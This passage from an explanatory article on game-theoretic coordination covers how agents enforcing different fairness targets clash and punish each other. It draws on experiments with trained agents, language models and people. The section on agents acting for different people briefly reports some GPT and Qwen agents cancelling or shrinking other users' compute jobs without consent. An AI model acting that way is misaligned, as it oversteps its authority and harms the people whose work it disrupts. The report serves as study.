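The averages equal the security values, 4/3 for firm 1 and 2/3 for firm 2. Over a 52-week year, firm 1 can expect to earn 68 and firm 2 to earn 34. Firm 2's target would have given each firm 104, and firm 1's target would have given 156 to firm 1 and 78 to firm 2, so each firm would have earned more under the other's target than it earns from the dispute.

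If firm 1's agent had started its alternation with S instead, the first week would have looked like agreement, with both firms earning 2, and the clash would have come in week 2.

Once both agents are attacking, neither has a reason to stop, because the other's attack keeps its average earnings the same whatever it plays. An agent that learns from its earnings would therefore find no move better than any other.

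### How long the punishment lasts

Many constructions use temporary punishment. Suppose both agents attack for T weeks after a clash and then return to the start of their own paths. Firm 1's agent plays B and firm 2's agent plays S, so they clash again and attack for another T weeks. The firms earn nothing in the clash week and average (4/3, 2/3) over the attack weeks, so their overall average is T/(T + 1) times that pair.

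Firm 1's agent might instead resume its alternation where it stopped, with S. The firms then get one week of (S,S) before the next clash, and their averages over the cycle of T + 2 weeks are somewhat higher.

| Weeks of attack after each clash | Firm 1's agent restarts with B | Firm 1's agent resumes with S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (1.11, 0.89) |
| 4 | (1.07, 0.53) | (1.22, 0.78) |
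| 9 | (1.20, 0.60) | (1.27, 0.73) |
| Permanent | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.67) |

If firm 1's agent restarts with B, both firms do better the longer the punishment lasts. The agents' random moves in attack weeks sometimes match by chance. When they forgive each other and try to return to cooperation, each repeats its earlier demand, so their moves never match.

In the last column, firm 1 prefers permanent attack and firm 2 prefers no punishment. Without punishment, firm 1's agent alternates while firm 2's agent plays S, so they match every second week and each firm averages 1 a week. Their combined earnings average 2 a week either way.

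However, neither firm gains by attacking alone. If firm 1's agent attacks while firm 2's agent keeps playing S, both firms average 2/3, whereas firm 1 would have averaged 1 by continuing to alternate. If firm 2's agent attacks while firm 1's agent keeps alternating, firm 1 averages 4/3 and firm 2 averages 5/6, which is again less than 1. An attack benefits the attacker only if it changes what the other agent does, and these agents don't change their targets.

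Designers may also choose different punishment lengths. Suppose firm 1's agent attacks for two weeks and firm 2's agent for four. When firm 1's agent returns to its path and plays B, firm 2's agent is still attacking and plays S two times in three. Firm 1's agent records each such S as a new deviation.

Godfather, Littman and Stone's agent, has no fixed punishment length. It returns to its half of the pair of actions it demands as soon as the other player has played the other half once. Suppose firm 1's Godfather demands (B,B) and firm 2's demands (S,S). In the long run they match on B in 3 weeks out of 16, match on S in 3, and mismatch in the other 10. Their average payoffs are (1.13, 0.56), each below that firm's security value. Some of the mismatches follow accidental concessions. In a week of mutual attack, firm 1's agent may happen to play S while firm 2's plays B. This counts as compliance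 for both agents, so each goes back to its own demand and they mismatch again the next week.

Littman and Stone did not test two such agents against each other, but they warned that the result could be poor because each agent is designed to play an opponent that will adapt.

An agent can also insist on a division without attacking. Firm 2's agent can keep the firms' payoffs equal by playing S every week, since both firms get 2 if firm 1's agent plays S and 0 if it plays B. Firm 1's agent can keep firm 1's average at twice firm 2's by playing B until the two match on B, then S until they match on S, and so on. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) studies strategies of this general kind, which let a player constrain long-run payoffs whether or not the other player follows an equilibrium. Either agent can enforce its own ratio, but only (0,0) satisfies both, and when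 the two meet they mismatch every week.

### When mutual attack is worse than the security values

In the running game, two players who attack permanently each average at least their security value, but this does not hold in every game. A defensive strategy maximizes a player's own worst-case payoff, while an attack strategy minimizes the other player's best-case payoff, and one strategy need not do both. Munoz de Cote and Littman's algorithm computes both kinds for each player. It attaches the attack strategies to the target as threats and returns the defensive ones only when the players have essentially nothing to gain from cooperation.

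The following game, a Prisoner's Dilemma with an added action P that hurts both players, separates the two kinds of strategy.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −2, −1 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Player 1 plays P** | −1, −2 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

A player that always plays D never gets less than −2, and an opponent that always plays P can prevent it from getting more, so the security value is −2 for each player. If both players use the attack strategy, P, each gets −3, which is less than the −2 either could have guaranteed itself. If both defend themselves with D instead, each gets 1.

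Littman and Stone's version of chicken has a milder form of the same problem. Each player can guarantee itself 1.5 by cooperating and can hold the other to 1.5 by defecting, but if both defect they get 1 each. In any two-player game, mutual attack gives each player at most its security value (1.5 here), because the other player's attack caps its payoff at that level. A player can get less if attacking back isn't its best reply.

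Designers still have a reason to use such costly punishments. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) discusses a game in which the punisher loses 2 a round while holding the offender to 0. In earlier proofs, a punisher that stopped punishing would itself be punished. In this game, each punishment in that series has to be longer than the one before. That works if players care only about long-run averages. If they value later rounds less, there is a limit to how severe even an endless punishment can be, so eventually the next threat is too weak.

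Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is mutual minimaxing. After any deviation, both players attack each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the path. If anyone deviates during the punishment, it restarts. A player accepts its share of the punishment because refusing would only delay the return to cooperation. The players also don't need to decide who was at fault, since both do the same thing whoever deviated.

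When both players share a target, the scheme works well in the three-action game. Suppose the target is (C,C) and the punishment is one round of (P,P). A player that defects gains 2 in that round and loses 6 in the next, when it gets −3 instead of 3. It gains nothing overall if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. A player that refuses to play P during the punishment gets −2 instead of −3, but then faces another round of −3 before returning to 3. It gains 1 and loses 6 a round later, so refusing isn't worthwhile either. Two agents that follow this plan never have to punish each other.

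Now suppose player 2's designer gives player 2's payoff more weight. Player 2's agent then aims to repeat three rounds of (C,C) followed by one of (C,D), for average payoffs of (2.25, 3.5). Player 1's agent still aims for (C,C) every round. Both agents punish deviations with one round of mutual minimaxing, and each plan is an equilibrium if both players follow it and are patient.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoffs | What the agents record |
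|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | C | C | 3, 3 | No deviation |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | Player 1's agent records a deviation |
| 5 | P | C | −1, −2 | Both agents record a deviation |
| 6 | P | P | −3, −3 | Both agents complete the punishment |

In round 5, player 1's agent expects both players to punish, so it treats player 2's C as a refusal and restarts the punishment. Player 2's agent expects (C,C) and treats player 1's P as an unprovoked attack. Both then play P in round 6, return to the start of their paths in round 7, and repeat the sequence. The average payoffs are (0.83, 1.5), well below either target.

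Longer punishments make this much worse. With ten rounds of (P,P) in each cycle, the averages are (−1.47, −1.2). With 23 or more, both players average less than their security value of −2, and with permanent punishment their averages approach −3. In the running game, by contrast, longer attacks raised the averages towards the security values.

The result also depends on how the agents interpret each other's punishment. Suppose each agent punishes for one round but doesn't expect the other to join in. Player 1's agent plays P in round 5 and returns to C in round 6. Player 2's agent retaliates in round 6 and returns to C in round 7, when player 1's agent retaliates in turn. They take turns attacking forever and average −1.5 each.

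Clifton and Riché built a safeguard against this kind of feud into their learning agents. An agent that is punishing announces this, and its counterpart does not punish back. If the two agents in the example did this and started over in round 6, they would average (1.6, 2.4). They would still clash every fifth round, because the announcement does not include the punisher's preferred target. The safeguard would probably help less in the running game, where both agents detect a deviation in the same week and neither has yet announced a punishment.

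### Why neither agent is faulty

If firm 1's engineers check the week 1 log, they will find that their agent followed its path and firm 2's agent departed from it. Firm 2's engineers will find the reverse. Both teams are right, because each agent's strategy forms an equilibrium with the partner its designer had in mind. Either agent would cooperate every week if tested against a copy of that partner.

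In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof of the basic folk theorem, players ignore any round in which both deviate at once. This works in the proof because an equilibrium only has to deter one player from changing its strategy while the other keeps to the plan. The rule does not help the two firms, since each agent counts its own move as correct and so records only the other's deviation.

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as the policies that comply with it, the policies for punishing violations, and a test that returns true if the history of play contains a deviation. The test can return true both for a partner that refuses to cooperate and for one that cooperates on other terms, so both can receive the same punishment. Stastny and colleagues argue that agents should treat normative disagreement differently from defection.

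A statistical test does not avoid the problem. Clifton and Riché's agents can't see their counterpart's policy, so they infer from its actions whether it is cooperating. They compare how well two models explain those actions. In the first, the counterpart is learning to maximize the welfare function, which in the experiments is the sum of the rewards. The second allows any kind of behavior. If the first model fits clearly worse, the agent punishes its counterpart. A counterpart sincerely maximizing a different welfare function would also fit the first model badly, so it could be punished too.

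Whether an agent punishes another for following a different rule depends on the game and on how the agent detects deviations. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) introduced approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which extends tit-for-tat to games complex enough to require deep learning. An amTFT agent switches from a cooperative policy to a punishment policy when it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues found that in the running game, amTFT does not classify play under a different welfare function as defection, probably because a player gains nothing from a mismatch. An agent aiming for (4,1) and one aiming for (2,2) therefore keep playing B and S, and both earn nothing.

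The same algorithm does punish in their asymmetric version of the Coin Game. The players can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Rules that favor equality sometimes let the other player take a coin for itself. An amTFT agent that maximizes total payoff classifies some of these moves as defection and retaliates.

Either enforcer would have succeeded against a partner that adapts. Against firm 1's agent, firm 2 gets 1.5 by following the alternation and only 2/3 if it provokes a permanent attack. Against firm 2's agent, firm 1 gets 2 by playing S every week and at most 4/3 under attack. A learner looking for its best response would comply in both cases if it can work out what triggers the punishment.

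Littman and Stone's experiments show why that condition matters. In a game called assurance, mutual cooperation pays 3 but defection is safer. Godfather averaged 2.81 against a learner that remembered its own previous action, but only 1.39 against a learner with no memory, which could not connect a punishment with the move that caused it. Both learners also chose a random action 10% of the time to explore. An enforcer with permanent punishment would soon have seen one of these random defections and punished the learner from then on, leaving it no way to return to cooperation. Godfather's quick forgiveness helps it teach a learner, though it does nothing to resolve a dispute between two enforcers.

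Littman and Stone concluded that the best pairings consist of a leader, which sets the terms, and a follower, which adapts to them. They noted that an agent has no clear way to tell which role to take against an unknown opponent.

### The choice of target as a game

The designers could foresee the clash and allow for it when choosing their targets. The choice then becomes a game between them, like the choice of a learning algorithm in Brafman and Tennenholtz's work. Clifton and Riché warn that designers who select equilibria of such a game independently may get poor results.

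If each designer chooses between the Nash target and the egalitarian target, and both agents punish permanently, the choice has these long-run payoffs:

| | Firm 2's agent enforces (3, 1.5) | Firm 2's agent enforces (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1's agent enforces (3, 1.5)** | 3, 1.5 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| **Firm 1's agent enforces (2, 2)** | 1.33, 0.67 | 2, 2 |

This game has the same structure as the running game. Both designers want to match, but firm 1 prefers one match and firm 2 prefers the other. In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues tabulated the payoffs of trained agents whose designers choose between a utilitarian and an inequality-averse welfare function. When each designer commits to a single function, the payoffs are the same as in the running game: (4,1) or (2,2) for a match and (0,0) for a mismatch.

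Applying a fairness rule to the new game doesn't settle which target to use, because each designer's rule again selects the target that designer already favored. The Nash rule, with the clash payoffs as the disagreement point, selects (3, 1.5), and the egalitarian rule, applied to the raw payoffs, selects (2, 2).

The game has two equilibria in which both designers choose the same target for certain, and a third in which they randomize. Let p and q be the probabilities that firm 1's and firm 2's designers, respectively, choose the Nash target rather than the egalitarian one. Firm 2 expects 1.5p + (2/3)(1 − p) if its designer chooses the Nash target and (2/3)p + 2(1 − p) if its designer chooses the egalitarian one. These are equal at p = 8/13. Firm 1 expects 3q + (4/3)(1 − q) from the Nash target and (4/3)q + 2(1 − q) from the egalitarian one, and these are equal at q = 2/7.

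In this mixed equilibrium, both agents enforce the Nash target about 18% of the time and the egalitarian target about 27% of the time. In the remaining 55%, they clash by enforcing different targets. In one clash out of five, both designers have conceded, so each agent enforces the target the other firm prefers. The average payoffs are about (1.81, 1.18). Both firms would do better if one reliably conceded and the other insisted, since even the conceding firm would get more than its current average: 2 for firm 1, or 1.5 for firm 2.

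Real designers are unlikely to choose a target by lottery, but the same probabilities apply to a designer who is unsure what the other will do. Firm 1's designer does better to choose the Nash target if the chance that firm 2's agent also enforces it is more than 2/7. Firm 2's designer does better to choose the egalitarian target if the chance that firm 1's agent enforces the Nash target is less than 8/13. If each designer thinks the other is equally likely to choose either target, firm 1's designer does best to choose the Nash target and firm 2's designer does best to choose the egalitarian one. Their agents are then certain to clash, even though both designers chose sensibly given what they believed.

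To see whether harsher punishment would make designers more careful, we can recalculate the mixed equilibrium for different clash payoffs while keeping the payoffs for agreement the same. The last row uses the payoffs for mutual attack in the three-action game.

| What happens after a clash | Clash payoffs | Firm 1 insists | Firm 2 accepts | Chance of a clash | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
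| Both agents keep to their own paths | (1, 1) | 67% | 33% | 56% | (1.67, 1.33) |
| Both attack permanently | (1.33, 0.67) | 62% | 29% | 55% | (1.81, 1.18) |
| Both attack for four weeks, then restart | (1.07, 0.53) | 60% | 33% | 54% | (1.70, 1.12) |
| The agents mismatch every week | (0, 0) | 57% | 40% | 51% | (1.20, 0.86) |
| Mutual attack costs each player 3 a week | (−3, −3) | 53% | 45% | 50% | (−0.27, −0.63) |

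Making the clash more costly makes it only slightly less likely, and its probability stays above one half however costly it becomes. When a clash is very costly, a firm has more to lose by insisting, but also more to lose by giving way, because the other firm might give way too. In the last row, both firms earn less on average than the zero they would have earned by never matching.

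## Experiments with trained agents and language models

The clashes so far involve strategies that a designer could write by hand. Trained agents learn their strategies, and possibly nobody knows in advance how they will act with an unfamiliar agent. Stastny and colleagues therefore trained agents on the game used as the running example and paired agents that had not trained together. Their March 2021 working draft gives the payoffs. Their November 2021 paper added a second asymmetric game and compared both games with standard test games for cooperation.

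The experiments compare self-play, in which both agents come from the same training run, with cross-play, in which they come from different runs. Cross-play more closely resembles two firms developing their agents separately.

### Two ways of learning to cooperate

One of their algorithms was LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each learner allows for its effect on what the other learns. Suppose each policy is a single adjustable number, θ1 for player 1 and θ2 for player 2, and V1 and V2 are the players' payoffs. An ordinary learner would move θ1 in whatever direction raises V1. LOLA adds a term to this update that is proportional to

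∂V1/∂θ2 × ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2

The first factor is how much player 1 gains if θ2 rises. The second is how much a higher θ1 strengthens player 2's incentive to raise θ2. A LOLA learner can therefore learn to reward behavior that benefits it without being given a fairness rule.

In the running game, the LOLA agents could remember only the previous week's moves. They could learn to play (B,B) every week, play (S,S) every week, or alternate between the two, but they couldn't keep track of a longer cycle. This is why most training runs ended near one of these three outcomes.

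The other algorithm, amTFT(w), is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat in which the designer chooses the welfare function w. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximizes w and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward. During play, it calculates how much more reward the other player got from its actual move than the cooperative move would have brought. The agent counts this excess as a debit and punishes when the debit indicates defection.

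Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions. The utilitarian one is the total payoff, so its target is (B,B), with payoffs (4,1). The inequity-averse one is the total minus β times the gap between the players' recent earnings. Ignoring the smoothing over recent weeks, (B,B) scores 5 − 3β and (S,S) scores 4, so the target is (S,S), with payoffs (2,2), when β is greater than 1/3.

### Payoffs in the running game

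In their working draft, Stastny and colleagues report 40 training runs for each method. For LOLA, they measured cross-play with 40 random pairs of agents from different runs.

| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
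| amTFT, both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one utilitarian and one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents earned about half as much with agents they hadn't trained with as with their training partners. The loss for mismatched pairs was probably larger, because some random pairs will have shared a target. Stastny and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned strategies similar to tit-for-tat, each punishing departures from its own path. The cross-play averages are close to the security values of 1.33 and 0.67, but an average over matched and mismatched pairs doesn't show that the agents were attacking each other.

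The cause is clearer in the amTFT results. Separate training lowered the payoffs of two utilitarian agents by only 3 or 4% and did not lower those of two inequity-averse agents. In the last row of the table, the algorithm and the game were the same and only the two agents' welfare functions differed from each other, yet the agents earned nothing.

Swapping the rules between the players made no difference. If firm 1's agent is inequity-averse and firm 2's is utilitarian, each designer has picked the rule that favors the other firm, but the agents play S and B and still mismatch. Even two enforcers that attack permanently would have earned more.

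Stastny and colleagues report that some runs with the utilitarian function settled on (2,2) instead of (4,1), and that they discarded those agents. This makes the results for same-rule pairs look better. A developer who tested an agent in self-play could notice the problem and discard the agent too. But without such a check, two firms could agree on the utilitarian rule and still deploy agents with different targets.

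### Games with one obvious way to cooperate

The same algorithms look much more reliable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Stastny and colleagues found that LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated. Agents from different runs also typically cooperated in the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 points when the other player picks up a coin of the first player's color.

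Stastny and colleagues used a normalized score to compare games with different payoffs. They scored each outcome under each of the two welfare functions in the experiment, on a scale from 0 (failed cooperation) to 1 (the best value of that function), and kept the higher score. In the running game, (4,1) scores 1 because it maximizes the total, (2,2) scores 1 because it is best under the inequity-averse function, and (0,0) scores 0.

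This scoring favors neither rule, but it also doesn't show which rule prevailed. It can slightly underrate other efficient outcomes too. For example, alternation, at (3, 1.5), reaches 90% of the maximum total and may score below 1, although no other outcome is better for both players.

By this measure, agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play in the two asymmetric games, and agents with different welfare functions generally did much worse. The exception was LOLA in the asymmetric Coin Game, where nearly all agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues labeled the agents slightly nearer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", but these hardly differed from the rest, so pairing the two groups caused little extra failure. The evidence that LOLA agents miscoordinate because their targets differ therefore comes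 mainly from the running game.

### Missing each other and punishing each other

The debit calculation explains why amTFT agents with different welfare functions fail to coordinate but don't punish each other in the running game, while they do punish each other in the asymmetric Coin Game. If a utilitarian agent expects (B,B) and firm 2's agent plays S, firm 2 earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by playing B, so no debit builds up to trigger punishment.

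In the Coin Game, by contrast, the players collect "cooperation" coins together, but these coins benefit the inequity-averse agent's partner more. The agent gains by taking a coin for itself to make up the difference, so a utilitarian partner records a debit.

The outcome there depended heavily on which player had which rule:

| Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
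| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 0.82 |
| Inequity-averse | Inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | 0.12 |
| Inequity-averse | Utilitarian | 0.92 |

This is probably because a clash occurs only when one player claims compensation and the other refuses it. In the third row, the player who gains less from the cooperation coins takes extra coins, and its partner punishes it. With the rules swapped, the player who gains more would tolerate those extra coins, but the other player never takes them. Mutual generosity is harmless in this game, but it leads to a mismatch in the running game.

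A designer would therefore need to fix two problems. An agent that stopped punishing fair-minded partners would do better in the Coin Game but would still earn nothing in the running game unless it could also change its target. Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that can switch between welfare functions, which is meant to solve both problems.

### Which match language models choose

Language models can play these games without being trained on them. Their targets come from the prompt or from tendencies acquired in earlier training. The language-model experiments described here show how models choose between equilibria and how well they carry out a plan available to both. None of them had two models with opposing fairness rules play a repeated asymmetric game, as Stastny and colleagues did with amTFT agents.

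The closest test uses Bach or Stravinsky under its older name, Battle of the Sexes. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models, two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, play the game for 50 rounds. Each model played copies of itself and each of the others in both roles. Player A preferred to match on Opera and player B on Football, and the prompt showed each player its own payoffs.

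When the models had to answer with only an action, three of the four coordinated almost perfectly with copies of themselves. The pairs that coordinated chose Opera, player A's favorite, in almost every round. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the choice of equilibrium followed the players' seats, although they warn that the order of the options in the prompt could also explain it. In the running game, such a habit would produce (4,1) without either agent considering what was fair.

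Reasoning step by step made player B more inclined to press for its own favorite. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured coordination as the distance from the players' action frequencies to the nearest equilibrium. This distance rose from 0.03 to 0.39 for the smaller Llama model and also rose for two other models. It fell from 0.30 to 0.03 for the smaller Qwen model, so reasoning doesn't always make coordination harder.

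The measure can miss a complete failure to coordinate. In the running game, if player 1 plays B in two weeks out of three and player 2 plays B only in the remaining week, their frequencies are exactly those of the mixed equilibrium, so the distance is 0. But the players never choose the same action, and both earn nothing.

Newer models also have trouble with this game. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models played copies of themselves. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, and 0 meant the worst Nash equilibrium. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, but at least 0.86 in the other four types of game. The experiment tests whether identical agents can coordinate, and a high score doesn't depend on which agent gets the larger share.

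*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) paired models from different developers on a much larger scale, with 25 models from seven companies playing 38 games. The models' coordination rates were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models from the same developer also differed. GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI developed along with GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 50.3% of the time. A firm that knows how a partner's agent behaves could therefore mispredict it after the partner upgrades it.

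Affonso's bargaining results bear more directly on conflicting demands. In a Nash demand game, each player asks for a share of a pie, and both get nothing if the requests add up to more than the whole. When different models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two models that each demanded 51% would slightly exceed the whole, while two that each demanded 32% would leave 36% of the pie unclaimed. Clashes should therefore be uncommon at these averages, but the game is symmetric, which makes an equal split the obvious choice. The results don't show what the models would demand if the players' positions were unequal.

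### Focal points

Players can match without a fairness rule if one option stands out to both. Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim was to choose the same answer as another player without communicating. They compared the models with people who had answered the same 28 questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

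The coordination measure is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random guessing scores about 1 and complete agreement scores 4. When asked to coordinate, the models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to favor central options, whereas people also used cultural cues. Asking the models to choose the most culturally relevant answer raised their scores to the human level or above.

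Models from the same family coordinated considerably better than mixed groups. A developer who tests an agent only with models from its own family could therefore overestimate how well it will coordinate with a competitor's agent. More reasoning didn't reliably improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often produced a long argument and then picked the first option in a list whose order Aharon and colleagues had shuffled.

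These questions involve pure coordination, since neither player cares which answer they agree on. Aharon and colleagues also point out that two players may have no common focal point if each finds a different equilibrium much more salient. This would happen in the running game if the larger total stood out to one agent and the equal split to the other.

They added a conflict of interest with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players have positions on a 9 × 9 board with disks of different values. Each player assigns every disk to one of the two players without seeing the other's choices. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any division on which they fully agree is an equilibrium, so a board with ten disks has 1,024 equilibria.

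Aharon and colleagues ran two sizes of GPT-oss against choices recorded from students. With the basic prompt, the smaller model's average payoff was 28.47 and its human partners' was 18.81, while the larger model averaged 28.53 and its partners 32.03. A developer who compared only the models' own payoffs would have missed how much less the smaller model's partners earned. Telling the smaller model to be greedy reduced its own average to 25.25 and its partners' to 15.00. The game tests coordination over who gets what, but each pair played it only once, and neither side could enforce a target by punishing the other.

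### Carrying out a shared target

In a repeated game, agents also have to achieve the target they have chosen. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested this by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five games, including Battle of the Sexes, for at least 200 rounds. After round 200, each further round took place with probability 0.75, so the agents never knew when the game would end.

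Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In the first, the model simply chose. In the second, it predicted the other player's next move and then responded. In the third, it inferred which strategy the other player was probably using, simulated what would happen under different strategies of its own, and chose the best. Each method played 20 games, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200. The results for Battle of the Sexes were:

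| Method | Reached some equilibrium | Followed the prescribed path | Followed the path without knowing the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Infer the other's strategy and simulate | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

For the second and third columns of results, the prompt described a particular cooperative path and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. In the last column, the agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results. The pattern was similar in the other four games. Models can therefore settle easily on some stable outcome and still fail to carry out a more demanding plan, even when both are given that plan.

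Kang's experiment avoids the problem of rival targets by giving both copies the same target, and the accompanying theorem doesn't solve it. Kang proved that agents of the third kind eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each agent's list of possible strategies for the other player includes the one that player uses. An agent that had never considered its partner's fairness rule might not meet this condition. The running game also has many equilibria, so converging to one wouldn't guarantee that the agents reach either designer's target, or even an efficient outcome.

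### Fairness in the models' reasoning

Some models mention fairness without having a formal rule. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents divide a shared resource by bidding and play a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses a quantity to produce and its profit falls as total production rises. The agents ran in separate sessions and couldn't read each other's reasoning.

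In one symmetric Cournot game, both agents began by producing 5, the selfish equilibrium. Agent 1 cut its production to 4 in the second round, agent 2 followed, and by round five both were producing 3.75, the quantity that maximizes their total profit. Each then earned 28.1 per round instead of 25. When the researchers made the other player produce 5.625 in round six, agent 1 retaliated by producing 5. It returned to 3.75 after the other player cut back.

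This looks like an agent enforcing a fair target, and the agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning. In the bidding game, though, the cooperation was partly a result of the researchers' prompt, which explained how both players could gain from low bids and told the agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation.

When the agents had no information about the other player's payoffs, they also guessed that those payoffs resembled their own. This works in a symmetric game, but in an asymmetric one it would lead each agent to compute its cooperative target from a different, mistaken version of the game.

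Yao and colleagues varied the agents' valuations, which set how much each gains per unit it produces. With a small gap the agents kept acting symmetrically, but with a large one they switched abruptly to selfish play. Equal production may break down because it can leave one agent worse off than selfish play would. In the symmetric game, both valuations are 15. If agent 1's is 16 and agent 2's is 14, and each still produces 3.75, agent 1 earns 31.9, which is less than the 36 it gets in the selfish equilibrium. The utilitarian target is no easier to agree on, because agent 1 would do all the producing and agent 2 would earn nothing. The agents weren't instructed to pursue either target, so the experiment shows cooperation failing under asymmetry but doesn't isolate a conflict between fairness rules.

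In other settings, models hardly mention fairness. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in every possible pairing on four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximize their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. GPT-5.2, one of the six, classified the reasons the models gave, and aversion to inequality almost never appeared.

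Repetition worked much better when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, and the average rose to 0.99. Two firms whose agents have already met can't rely on that kind of selection.

CoopEval mostly tests whether models can avoid defection, since each game has an outcome that counts as full cooperation. Its results for contracts may also bear on how to divide the gains. When the models could propose and vote on binding payments, the average score reached 0.80. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, much less than it would have received.

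### Agents that act for different people

Practical tasks raise a similar problem when several people's agents need the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person their own agent to using a single coordinating agent for everyone. The study ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The models could handle each request on its own, but they couldn't fully satisfy all the requests together.

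In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Opus 5 agents never canceled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, but GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run.

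Communication didn't always improve coordination. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients and rebooked the people those patients displaced in 81% of cases without direct messages and 70% with them. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that communication consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce it in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.

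Many of the team failures had little to do with fairness. In the computing task, agents in larger teams often did nothing. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, a person's request nearly always reached the agent that finalized the order, but that agent had often acted before reading it. These failures can happen even if everyone agrees on what a fair outcome would be.

Identical agents can also miscoordinate because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average, and 7.25 when each agent saw a different number in its prompt. Giving all nine the same number reduced the average to 5.12. The different numbers helped the agents make different choices, whereas the running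 game requires agents to make the same choice.

One experiment by Paliskara and colleagues bears more directly on how agents choose a target. Four people each wanted a code change merged before a deadline, and there wasn't time for all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents achieved 78%. The teams often merged changes in an order that had little to do with the changes' value. Both kinds of team reached 97% when the researchers told every agent the release manager's priority order and added a lead agent that announced which change to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone.

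## Experiments with people who hold different fairness rules

Experiments with people give more direct evidence than experiments with trained agents and language models about punishment between parties who each think they are being fair. Since the late 1970s, economists have had people play games in which two defensible fairness rules give different divisions.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

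Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide a set of lottery tickets. A player with 60% of the tickets had a 60% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. The players sat at separate terminals and had a fixed time to exchange messages and proposals. If they did not agree in time, neither could win anything.

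With tickets, each player can end up with only two amounts, so the chance of winning can serve as the player's payoff regardless of attitude to risk. The game is symmetric when payoffs are measured this way, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select an equal split of the tickets, worth $10 on average to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player. If payoffs are measured in dollars, the egalitarian rule instead gives the $5 player 80% of the tickets and the $20 player 20%, so each gets $4 on average. Two people who both believe in equal gains can therefore disagree because one measures gains in chances of winning and the other in dollars.

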